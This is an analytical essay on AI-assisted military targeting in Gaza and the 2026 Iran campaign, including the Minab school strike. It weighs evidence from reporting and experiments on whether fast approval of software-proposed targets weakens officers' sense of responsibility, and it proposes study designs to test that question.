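Later events in the war suggest that having the software didn't determine the pace of bombing. Israel used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023 and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024. Yet in March 2024, the army's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI reached nearly 200 times its level in the week before the war, according to internal company data that the Associated Press reviewed (Fortune, 2025). Those commercial services are separate from the Gospel and Lavender. The bombing slowed for several reasons, including the need to save ammunition, so the decline doesn't show how much effect the tighter rules had on their own.

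### Anger, quotas and the sense of responsibility

Permission to kill 20 civilians set a limit on what an officer could approve, but it does not explain how readily the officer approved it. A moral buffer is one possible explanation. Another is that anger, permissive orders and pressure for targets would have led officers to approve targets just as readily from a handwritten list.

A lot of evidence supports each part of this. Five senior officers told Kingsley that the mood in the army after 7 October was "harbu darbu", a phrase that means attacking an enemy without restraint. A dozen officers recalled that some colleagues became less strict about protocol. Five said many officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. +972 Magazine reported that in Unit 8200, Sariel sent subordinates a daily "war dashboard" of militants killed. One source compared the officers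 watching it to people following a football game.

Soldiers on the ground have described similar killing without software recommending targets. *Israel’s leaders slam a news report on a Gaza ‘killing field’* (OPB, 2025) relays a soldier's account to Haaretz of troops firing machine guns and mortars at crowds who posed no threat as they waited for food. The army rejected the accusations and said soldiers had no instructions to shoot deliberately at civilians. *Whistleblower Israeli soldiers describe killing unarmed Palestinians as they ‘demolish’ Gaza* (The Independent, 2025) reports that soldiers in a British television documentary said commanders had told them to ignore international law and "take revenge on them all". If these accounts are accurate, anger and permissive orders were enough to make some people kill readily. Software may still have had a further effect on officers working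 at screens.

The newest testimony from those officers is in Abraham and Szor's (2026) documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The directors say they interviewed 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, over three years. They had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so the film isn't independent confirmation of the Lavender report.

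One officer in the film says that in hundreds of cases he knew a family was at home before he approved the bombing. He could hear a man talking to his wife, a television programme or a crying baby. Asked why he went ahead, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." This is hard to explain as a moral buffer, because he had a vivid idea of who would die, which a very short review is supposed to prevent. He also gave the purpose of the campaign as his reason and did not mention a machine. Another participant, asked why they took part, answered "because we wanted to", according to The Film Verdict.

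Other testimony suggests more distance. The National (2026) reports that participants compared the work to a video game and believed that no one in Gaza was innocent. One had always seen the Nazis as pure evil and had begun to wonder what that made him. The comparison with a game fits Cummings's worry about interfaces, but watching people through a screen could produce the same feeling without any software recommending whom to kill. Believing that everyone is guilty would also make approval easier, even without software. Abraham told Screen Daily that some officers spoke out of shame and others with a certain pride, and the proud ones evidently still saw the work as their own.

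The film can't show how common these feelings were. Abraham and Szor say they deliberately spent little time on the soldiers' motives, to keep attention on the victims. Ben Daniel argues that acting on scores lets officers see themselves as technicians. That is close to Cummings's idea, but it is a commentator's interpretation, and confirming it would require asking the officers directly.

The IDF contested the film on 11 September 2026, saying that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had taken part in what they described. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that three weeks later the army denied that it had let AI select targets, ignored the results of strikes or approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths. The last denial concerns single strikes and doesn't address Kingsley's separate finding that an order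 of 8 October 2023 allowed the day's strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians in total. The army removed that limit two days later.

According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the army also objected that the film relied on uncorroborated testimony from junior intelligence staff. This objection is fair when a junior officer is describing national strategy, but it is weaker when the officer is describing a shift at a screen, and it has almost no force when the officer is describing how the work felt. None of the army's replies deals with feelings, so the claim that reviewers felt less responsible has gone largely unanswered. That claim also has the weakest evidence, which consists of a few remarks to Abraham, the best known of them ambiguous, and scattered comments in the film from people with good reason to be numb or angry.

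According to the Post's investigation, reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human analyst. This limits who could have had a moral buffer of this kind, because commanders who didn't know that software had proposed a target couldn't take comfort in the fact that a machine had chosen it. A long list of targets could still have made each approval feel routine, and lower-level analysts could see the basis for a prediction.

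### What would separate the explanations

A direct test would compare how the same officers, in the same weeks and under the same rules, treated targets proposed by software and targets found by people. If they checked both equally little and approved wrong targets equally often, anger, orders and pressure would be enough to explain their behaviour. If they checked the software's proposals less, the software made a difference. That result alone wouldn't show a moral buffer, since officers who trusted the software too much would behave the same way. Researchers would also have to ask the officers whose decision each approval had seemed to be, preferably soon afterwards and before they learned who had died.

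The 20-civilian rule applied from the first afternoon of the war, when anger was presumably close to its height, but Abraham's sources said the army didn't adopt Lavender's lists wholesale until about two weeks later. If reviews of junior suspects became more perfunctory only then, software would be a more likely cause than anger. But the army had exhausted its target bank, and the pressure to find new names was growing during the same two weeks, which could also explain the change.

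The tightening of the rules allows the opposite comparison. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat, and by late January they needed it for nearly all such strikes. If officers started checking names more carefully as soon as the rules changed, while using the same software, that would support the rival explanation.

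Investigators may not be able to make all these comparisons even with full access. A former senior official told the Post he wasn't sure that even the people preparing the intelligence reports knew which parts came from an algorithm. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the army rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even when it reviewed a strike. Without knowing who died, investigators would have difficulty telling which approvals had been mistakes.

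In December 2024 the army said a panel appointed by the chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes. By then no one had been charged over the air campaign, and only two officers were known to have lost their posts, over a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers. Owen (2026), in *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended*, counts two soldiers convicted of harming Palestinians since 7 October 2023. Prosecutors ask whether somebody broke the rules, so even many more cases might reveal little about officers who followed them. The army's panel would be better placed to learn about those officers if it asked for the review logs and questioned the people who had worked through the lists.

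## Whether fast approval weakens the sense of responsibility

Nobody seems to have published a study in which researchers asked targeting officers, soon after a shift, whose decision each approval seemed to be. The claim that fast approval weakens officers' sense of responsibility therefore depends mostly on a philosophical argument and on experiments with people who weren't approving real strikes.

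### How systematic killing could erode restraint

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who study the ethics of war, make the argument most fully in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023). They wrote the article about autonomous weapons and then extended the argument to software that leaves the approval to a person.

Renic and Schwarz begin with history. Many of the worst atrocities have been cold and orderly, though rage causes some. In the Boer War, British forces swept whole districts clear of civilians and counted a weekly "bag" of guerrillas. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by body count. In systems like these, officials sort people into a category that soldiers may kill, judge success by numbers, and divide the work so that nobody does all of it. Renic and Schwarz object when calculating, classifying and optimising come to dominate how armies kill. They don't object to organisation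 as such, since armies have always had it and the laws of war are themselves a set of fixed rules.

Soldiers often can't be sure whether they may lawfully attack a particular person. Renic and Schwarz's next premise is that restraint depends on this doubt, which gives soldiers a reason to stop and consider holding fire. A system that settles the question in advance, by category or by score, removes that reason.

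The mechanism comes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 attempt to explain how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Kelman thought hatred mattered less than whatever weakens people's usual inhibitions, and he named three processes that weaken them. Authorisation means deferring to a legitimate authority, so that a person acts without really making a decision. Routinisation breaks the work into steps, which leaves fewer chances for moral questions to come up and keeps attention on the details. Dehumanisation strips the victims of the status that would make harming them seem wrong.

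Renic and Schwarz argue that AI strengthens all three. Operators who can't follow how the software reached its output have little choice but to defer to it, so the software takes the place of the authority. Speed and the division of labour make the work routine. Targets appear as patterns in data, which makes it harder to see them as people. Renic and Schwarz conclude that the people doing the killing lose some of their capacity for moral judgment, the people on the list lose moral standing, and armies become more likely to kill people they shouldn't.

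Shortly after the first reports on the Gospel, Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, applied this to systems in which a person approves every target. That person's presence does little to reassure them, because they doubt that anyone working at such speed will stay inclined, or even able, to check. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) likewise warns that some systems reduce the approving human to a "nominal input". Another recent restatement, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026), adds the risk of moral deskilling, in which people who seldom make moral judgments get worse at making them.

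Only authorisation is a moral buffer in the strict sense, because it changes whose act the killing seems to be. When approval is routine, an officer may never consider who is responsible. An officer who has stopped seeing the targets as people might feel entirely responsible for killing them without being troubled by it. So if an experiment found no drop in felt responsibility, much of the argument would be unaffected.

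A more basic weakness of the historical premise is that Renic and Schwarz mostly chose episodes that ended in atrocity. These episodes show that many atrocities were systematic, but to show that systematic killing usually turns into atrocity, Renic and Schwarz would also need to examine orderly campaigns that stayed within their limits.

The American drone programme is the closest of their cases to AI-assisted targeting. Officials first justified it as a way to kill confirmed, senior terrorists, and Renic and Schwarz argue that standards slipped as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama said in 2020 that the machinery of the programme "started becoming too easy", and that he had to remind everyone involved that it wasn't target practice. This is good evidence for routinisation because it comes from the person in charge. But Obama also said that he imposed substantial reforms, so people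 inside a routine can sometimes notice its effects on them.

### What defenders of the technology reply

Distant and routine killing is much older than AI. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, cites CAPTOR, a sea mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine, and "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing who is there. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) accept that this history matters, but reply that a soldier who fires into an area still understands what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it.

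That reply works well for a machine that fires by itself, but less well for decision-support software, because the officer who approves a target also understands what killing means. Schwarz and Renic say that approval has become mechanical too, and cite the Maven operator who could sign off on 80 targets an hour. They write that decision-makers are "required" to do this, but the figure was the operator's estimate of what he could manage, and nobody has shown that it was a quota. They also concede that systematic killing came before the technology, and claim only that the technology makes it worse. Historical examples can't show how much worse, because none of them lets us compare the same work with and without the software.

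*The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025) argues that people are the problem, citing research on how fear, anger and fatigue distort their judgment. It also argues that armies will find it easier to improve machines than soldiers. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) describes, and opposes, the roboticist Ron Arkin's argument that autonomous weapons wouldn't seek revenge or get scared. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that decision-support systems lack the emotions that lead to war crimes.

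Letting a calm process choose the target seems better than letting a furious person do it, but furious people may still set the threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths. An officer may also be calm because the evidence is clear or because the decision doesn't seem to be theirs, and only the second would be a moral buffer.

Anger may also be a smaller part of the problem than this exchange implies. Renic and Schwarz cite a finding that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. More accurate identification software could prevent some such casualties, regardless of its effect on anyone's emotions.

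A different reply is that people who kill from a distance can suffer badly for it. Renic and Schwarz open their article with Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot who had a fairly minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima and later became a psychiatric patient, tormented by guilt. The philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote to Eatherly, feared that people were becoming "screws in a machine" and could no longer imagine the effects of what they did. Yet Eatherly imagined those effects vividly, despite his minor role. Renic and Schwarz also acknowledge many accounts of the intimacy and psychological strain of drone strikes. They suggest that dehumanisation in the drone programme took hold mainly in policy, rather than among the people carrying out the strikes.

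These cases count against the idea that distance and division of labour always numb people. They are less useful for judging how people feel while doing the work, because the evidence of Eatherly's guilt comes from letters written more than a decade afterwards. The comparison with drone crews is also imperfect. A crew may watch a man for days and then see the explosion, but an officer working quickly through a queue of targets sees a summary and may never learn what happened.

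Some defenders of autonomous weapons expect the same effect that critics do, but welcome it. Renic and Schwarz quote Cappuccio and colleagues, who argue that such weapons could relieve soldiers of "the burden of killing" and spare them moral injury, the lasting distress of having done something one believes was wrong. If they are right, the moral buffer exists and protects the soldier. It would also endanger civilians if people who feel less burdened approved strikes they would otherwise have refused.

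Finally, software could strengthen the sense of responsibility if officers used the time it saves to consider other explanations and reach a judgment that feels like their own. Heller makes a related point about accuracy, arguing that software that helps soldiers identify targets correctly would "enable" their judgment more than hamper it. Heller treats whether software enables or hampers judgment as an empirical question.

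### Experiments on accepting bad advice

Most of the relevant experiments measure reliance, meaning how often people change their answer to match the advice. They test whether reviewers miss errors but can't show whether the reviewers felt less responsible.

The best-known of these experiments involves simulated killing. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people eight aerial images, each for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's answers were random, though participants didn't know this. It told them at the start that it could make mistakes, and that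 the final decision was theirs.

The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 online. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. They reversed their decision about whether to kill 62 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. Giving the robot a friendly, humanlike form made little difference. In the second experiment, one version of the robot gave its verdicts only in a text box, which is closer to real targeting software, and participants still reversed themselves 65 per cent of the time.

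These are large effects, but the task made deference fairly reasonable. Participants could check the robot's advice only against a fading memory, never learned whether they had been right, and in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues didn't include a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as often to another person. The machines were scripted robots built for the experiment, and people who have since spent years catching chatbots' mistakes might respond differently.

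Holbrook and colleagues did not ask participants how responsible they felt, but two of their results are relevant. People who gave way in the first experiment were no surer afterwards than before, with average confidence of about 48 on a scale of 0 to 100, so many acted on a judgment they were unsure of. People who had first seen civilians were also less likely to reverse their judgment than people who had first seen enemies. Participants were therefore easier to sway away from killing than toward it, which suggests that they had not left the moral part of the decision entirely to the machine.

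Prior experience with AI also affects reliance on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants received advice supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described this source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

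The survey took place in 2022, when few members of the public had used a chatbot, so the share of people at each point on this curve has surely changed. The upper end of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the AI knowledge questions correctly. Still, the result gives some reason to worry about officers who have had only a short introduction to a targeting system. Like the robot experiments, the result concerns missed errors.

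The West Point experiment used the same task, and Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated people from the 2022 survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the survey respondents did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake. The researchers also estimated the rates for only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These were 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the survey respondents.

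Those rates are far below the ones in the robot experiments, probably because the aircraft was still on the screen when people judged it, whereas the symbol in the robot experiments had gone. If so, a reviewer who can see the evidence may resist bad advice fairly well, even with only seven or ten seconds for the first judgment, while one who sees only a recommendation will mostly follow it.

The cadets responded more to how reliable the adviser was said to be than to whether it was a machine. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and about equally often for an AI and a human analyst. This is indirect evidence about confidence scores, because the description applied to the adviser as a whole, while a score applies to one target. It suggests that a high score would make officers more likely to agree, but it doesn't show that they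 would feel less responsible for agreeing.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, so distrust appeared to be much more common than excessive trust. That figure looks inflated. Each of the 236 cadets had a four-in-nine chance of receiving AI advice in each of the five easier rounds, which should produce about 524 trials with advice. This is close to the published total of 516, so the total seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The researchers counted advice as followed only when a cadet switched answers, so a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would apparently count as having rejected good advice. Some of the distrust was probably real, but the figure can't show how much.

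Distrust of the machine can kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Heller concludes that when the software is accurate, the human reviewer is likely to be the source of error. A policy that only encouraged officers to overrule the machine could therefore make targeting worse.

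Two earlier studies directly tested how time pressure affects missed errors. In a luggage-screening task by Rieger and Manzey in 2022, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, and they performed worse under the shorter limit whether or not they had an automated aid. Tatasciore and Loft found in 2024 that people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of an automated adviser's mistakes when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

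### Experiments on feeling responsible

The experiment closest to the critics' claim took place at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers to play drone operators and decide whether to attack groups of enemies. In some scenarios attacking was clearly right or wrong. In others attacking would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger friendly troops. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without a recommendation from an AI. After each decision they saw a picture of the outcome, then rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

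The average rating of felt responsibility was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 with a 15-second limit and 70.8 with a 4-second limit. In the morally difficult scenarios, the shorter limit lowered the rating from 73.8 to 70.3. All these differences were statistically significant and are direct evidence for two parts of the critics' claim, that machine advice and haste each reduce felt responsibility.

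The reductions were small, however. The AI lowered the average rating by 3 per cent of the 200-point scale, and time pressure lowered it by just over 1 per cent. The AI's effect looks large by the usual statistical measure, partial eta squared, which is the share of otherwise unexplained variation that the AI accounts for (0.25 here). It looks large because the study compared each person's ratings with and without the AI, which makes a modest but fairly consistent shift stand out. Even with the AI, people rated themselves well towards the "fully responsible" end.

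It's also unclear whether participants' sense of responsibility affected what they did. Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people lean on the AI and alter their decisions, but the only factor they report as affecting how often participants attacked is the type of scenario. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest change in behaviour. They also don't report that time pressure and AI advice together lowered the sense of responsibility by more than the sum of their separate effects, although critics of fast AI-assisted approval worry mainly about the combination.

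The result is hard to apply to a targeting cell because three features of the design could have made the moral buffer look smaller than it would be in practice. Participants read the scenario before the AI gave its advice, whereas officers in a queue see the recommendation first, which might weaken their sense of having decided. Participants also rated themselves after every decision, which may have kept responsibility on their minds. Finally, they saw each outcome, which some of the officers in Gaza never did.

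Each person worked both with and without the AI, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and adjusted their ratings to fit. A lower rating could also be accurate, because somebody who received advice shared the decision to some extent. They might have given the same rating after advice from a colleague. The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show that software reduces the sense of responsibility more than an ordinary staff process does.

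The same team found a similar reduction in another drone experiment with military cadets, *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* (2025), where the AI was either aggressive or conservative. The AI's advice shifted the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when working with either version. Although both changed in this experiment, one change didn't necessarily cause the other. An aggressive AI could change someone's mind about the target and, separately, make the decision feel shared.

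The team also used an indirect measure of agency, the sense of causing what happens, and this measure rose in the morally difficult cases. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) found a similar split in online experiments unrelated to killing. People who believed that a virtual partner might act in a shared task reported feeling less in control. But according to PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, they also perceived the delay between their own action and its result as shorter than when they worked alone. Psychologists take a shorter perceived delay as a sign of stronger agency because people tend to perceive the delay as shorter when they caused the result themselves.

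It isn't obvious which measure to believe. The critics' claim is about conscious feelings, so the ratings are more relevant, and they went down. But the indirect results are a reason not to describe these people as cogs. They may have sensed clearly that they caused the outcome but, when asked, judged the machine partly responsible. An officer in that position could feel fully responsible for a strike later, when the machine no longer seems like much of an excuse.

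Other people may not accept the AI's recommendation as an excuse. *Who is controlling whom?*, which draws on experiments about AI in security decisions, warns that human overseers could become "moral scapegoats" for the system's mistakes. An officer could feel less responsible and still take more blame than their influence over the decision warrants.

### How far students and volunteers can stand in for officers

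In 2023 Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect ordinary people to do it differently. Three years later, the comparison with West Point cadets found that the cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were mostly men while the public sample was mostly women. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and AI background, but they couldn't isolate the effect of military training. Still, it's reasonable to suspect that experiments on students and online volunteers overstate how often trained officers accept bad advice.

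No similar comparison exists for felt responsibility, and it isn't clear which way the difference would go. Armies teach officers that they answer for their orders, which could make a moral buffer weaker than in civilians. But officers also learn to rely on procedure and to trust that others have done their part, which could make it stronger. Cadets have had some of this training but little or none of the experience. The Belgian sample included officers, but its average age was 26, and the published results don't separate officers from cadets.

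Most of these experiments are also very short. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, notes that most earlier work used brief interactions and dilemmas with only two options. Routinisation, as Kelman described it, takes repetition. A participant is still getting used to the controls at the twelfth simulated decision, but an officer who has made two thousand decisions over several weeks may no longer think about each one. If a moral buffer builds up slowly, these experiments would mostly miss it. They would also miss the opposite effect, distress that accumulates until the officer can no longer do the job.

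Stakes also matter. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that errors could kill children, and participants said they took the task seriously, but everybody knew that no one would die. Knowing this could make participants feel less responsible in every condition, leaving less room for software to reduce that feeling further. Alternatively, it could make them more willing to claim responsibility, since they would not have to live with it afterwards.

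### A direct test

A direct test would vary queue length, review time and the confidence score, the three features that critics blame. Officers and analysts with targeting experience would review the same 20 simulated files. Half would see 8 entries waiting in the queue at any time and half would see 80, but everyone would stop after 20 so that a longer queue didn't mean more work. Half would have 20 seconds for each file and half would have three minutes. Half would see a confidence score and half would know only that the target had passed the threshold. Randomly assigning people to each combination would give eight groups.

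A longer review normally gives people more information as well as more time to think, so the experiment needs to separate the two. The experimenters could keep some of the files short enough to read in 20 seconds. On those files, both groups would know the same things, and any difference in felt responsibility would come from the time itself. Randomly assigning review times would also settle the direction of causation, because officers who already felt detached couldn't choose to hurry.

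The test also needs a comparison with ordinary staff work. The experimenters would tell half of each group that software had proposed the targets, and the other half that a team of analysts had. If a long queue and a high score reduced the sense of responsibility equally in both cases, the moral buffer would come from bureaucracy, and removing the AI wouldn't help.

Some files would contain evidence that the target was wrong or doubtful. After a few of the approvals, before anyone learned the outcome, the officers would estimate the chance that the target was correct and say how much the decision had been their own. Asking only occasionally would avoid reminding them of their responsibility every time. They could also hold a file for further checking, but they would lose part of their break if they did. This would show whether they were willing to give something up to have a doubt checked.

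Researchers could tell the main explanations apart by measuring belief, conduct and felt responsibility separately. The table shows what each explanation predicts for doubtful targets when the queue is long, the review is short and a high score is on the screen, compared with the opposite conditions.

| Explanation | Stated chance that the target is correct | Approvals | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
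| Automation bias | Higher | More | Unchanged |
| Pressure to clear the queue | Unchanged | More | Unchanged |
| Moral buffer that changes conduct | Unchanged | More | Lower |
| Moral buffer that doesn't change conduct | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower |

Real results would be less clear, since several of these could happen at once. The most informative comparison would be between officers who thought a target had the same chance of being correct, say 70 per cent. If those who saw a score approved the target more often and felt less responsible, trust in the software couldn't easily explain the difference, because they were no more confident that the target was correct than the others were.

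Such an experiment would need a lot of people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need roughly this many in each of the two groups they are comparing:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the difference in standard deviations, which measure how much people vary. For a small effect of 0.2, that comes to 400 officers per group, or 800 in total. The same 800 could test queue length, review time and score display, because each officer is in one of the two groups for every comparison. Testing whether haste has a larger effect when a score is on the screen would take about four times as many officers, if the difference between the two effects were also 0.2.

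Few armies could spare 3,200 targeting officers. Far fewer would be needed if each officer worked under several conditions, as in the Belgian experiment, but the officers could then guess the purpose more easily. It would be cheaper to add the questions and the planted errors to exercises that armies already run, such as the American Scarlet Dragon series in which the Army developed Maven. The officers would then use their own software under their own commanders for days at a time. Repeating the questions over several exercises would show whether the sense of responsibility fades with practice.

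## The 2026 Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

Maven, which the Army developed partly through exercises, had its largest test so far in the 2026 war with Iran. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, and US Central Command used the platform to plan and run the American part of the campaign. In the first hours, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Critics quickly blamed AI, and officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later said it was partly to blame.

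### What Maven and Claude did

The most detailed early account is the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, which appeared on 11 March and drew on more than a dozen anonymous sources. The newspaper reported that while the Americans were planning the war, Maven suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also reported that AI tools evaluated strikes once they were under way. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that Maven also helped to choose the weapons.

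Maven also contained Claude, Anthropic's large language model. Reports differ on what Claude did. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that it scanned and summarised documents. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets.

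These accounts may describe the same work. A model that reads thousands of reports and pulls out the places they mention is summarising documents and, in a loose sense, identifying targets. Even a summary can affect a decision, because the reviewer may never see what it leaves out.

According to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon because it forbade the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the model.

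On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". He said the tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or days. He also said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

Nothing in the later reporting contradicts Cooper's assurance. A former senior defence official told the Post that a three-star commander usually approves targets after legal advisers have reviewed them. But Cooper didn't say what information the people approving targets would look at or how long they would have. The assurance also seems to have held at Minab, where people approved the target and the missile still hit a school.

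### The pace of the campaign

Reports about the first day give almost the same number for targets proposed and targets struck. *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (NDTV, 2026) and The Decoder say that the software proposed about 1,000 targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which is close to the CSIS figure for American forces. Both could be true if commanders accepted nearly everything Maven proposed, or if many of the targets they struck came from elsewhere. Some reporters may also have confused the two figures.

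Commanders could have accepted nearly every recommendation without rubber-stamping them. The Israeli army said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war, so people had presumably removed many bad candidates before Maven ranked the rest.

By 11 March, the twelfth day of the campaign, American forces had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day. An Israeli official told the Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. The American rate is close to the roughly 430 a day that Israel reported for its first five weeks in Gaza, although Iran is far larger and Israel was striking it too.

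The pace after that is uncertain. O'Connor gives 13,000 targets by the one-month mark, which would mean the Americans kept hitting around 440 a day. But *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) gives a similar number, 13,500, for American strikes rather than targets, and says that Maven supported almost all of them. Israel made about 1.8 strikes for each target it hit. If the Americans did the same, 13,500 strikes would cover only about 7,600 targets, and the pace after 11 March would have fallen by more than two-thirds. All these figures concern targets proposed or struck, and no one has published how many targets people reviewed or how long they spent on each.

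In a television interview quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said people would remember the war as the first large-scale combat operation that AI had really driven and made "substantially more productive". Palantir sells the product, but he may be right by the narrow measure of targets struck on the first day.

By July, Cooper was reportedly telling the White House that the Americans had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran. Israel's air force had the same problem in Gaza years earlier. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He also said operators had very little time to review the intelligence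 behind each target, but gave no figure.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base as one compound. From 2015 a wall separated them, and by early 2016 the school had its own entrances. Google Earth images show a play area as early as 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

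American records were out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, maintains a database of thousands of potential targets. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. For the Minab site, that agency was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff, but the person who explained this to the Post wasn't sure which.

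The Decoder describes the database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and congressional auditors reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. An outdated entry for a minor naval site in southern Iran was therefore probably fairly ordinary.

One analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, so the people who later prepared the strike never saw the note. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times with this finding, while *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) credits a Bloomberg report from June. They are probably the same report, since The Decoder says the intelligence agency was replying to Bloomberg. In the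 Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an American official gave a similar account but said the analyst had identified the building as a school. In the Bloomberg version the analyst saw only "changes", which would have been a much weaker warning even if it had reached the right people.

Staff reviewed the building several times over the years without updating its entry. The Decoder relays a New York Times finding that the imagery they used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the wall, entrances and playground were already there, so the age of the pictures can't fully explain the mistake. The pictures may not have been sharp enough, but more likely the reviewers saw a military site because the file already listed it as one. Albergotti's sources said people had little reason to doubt the label unless they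 compared older images with current ones.

If each reviewer starts from the same label and the same picture, a fifth approval adds little information to the first. But a target that has passed five reviews looks very safe to the next person who sees it.

The last chances to catch the error came shortly before the war. Planners added hundreds of new locations in the final weeks, while the administration was demanding an overwhelming first blow. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers would normally look over the targets again. If something seemed odd, they could ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It's unclear whether anyone did so for Minab, or whether Central Command asked for vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Yet three people who know the process told the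 Post that, because of the campaign's speed and scale, older targets may not have been vetted again.

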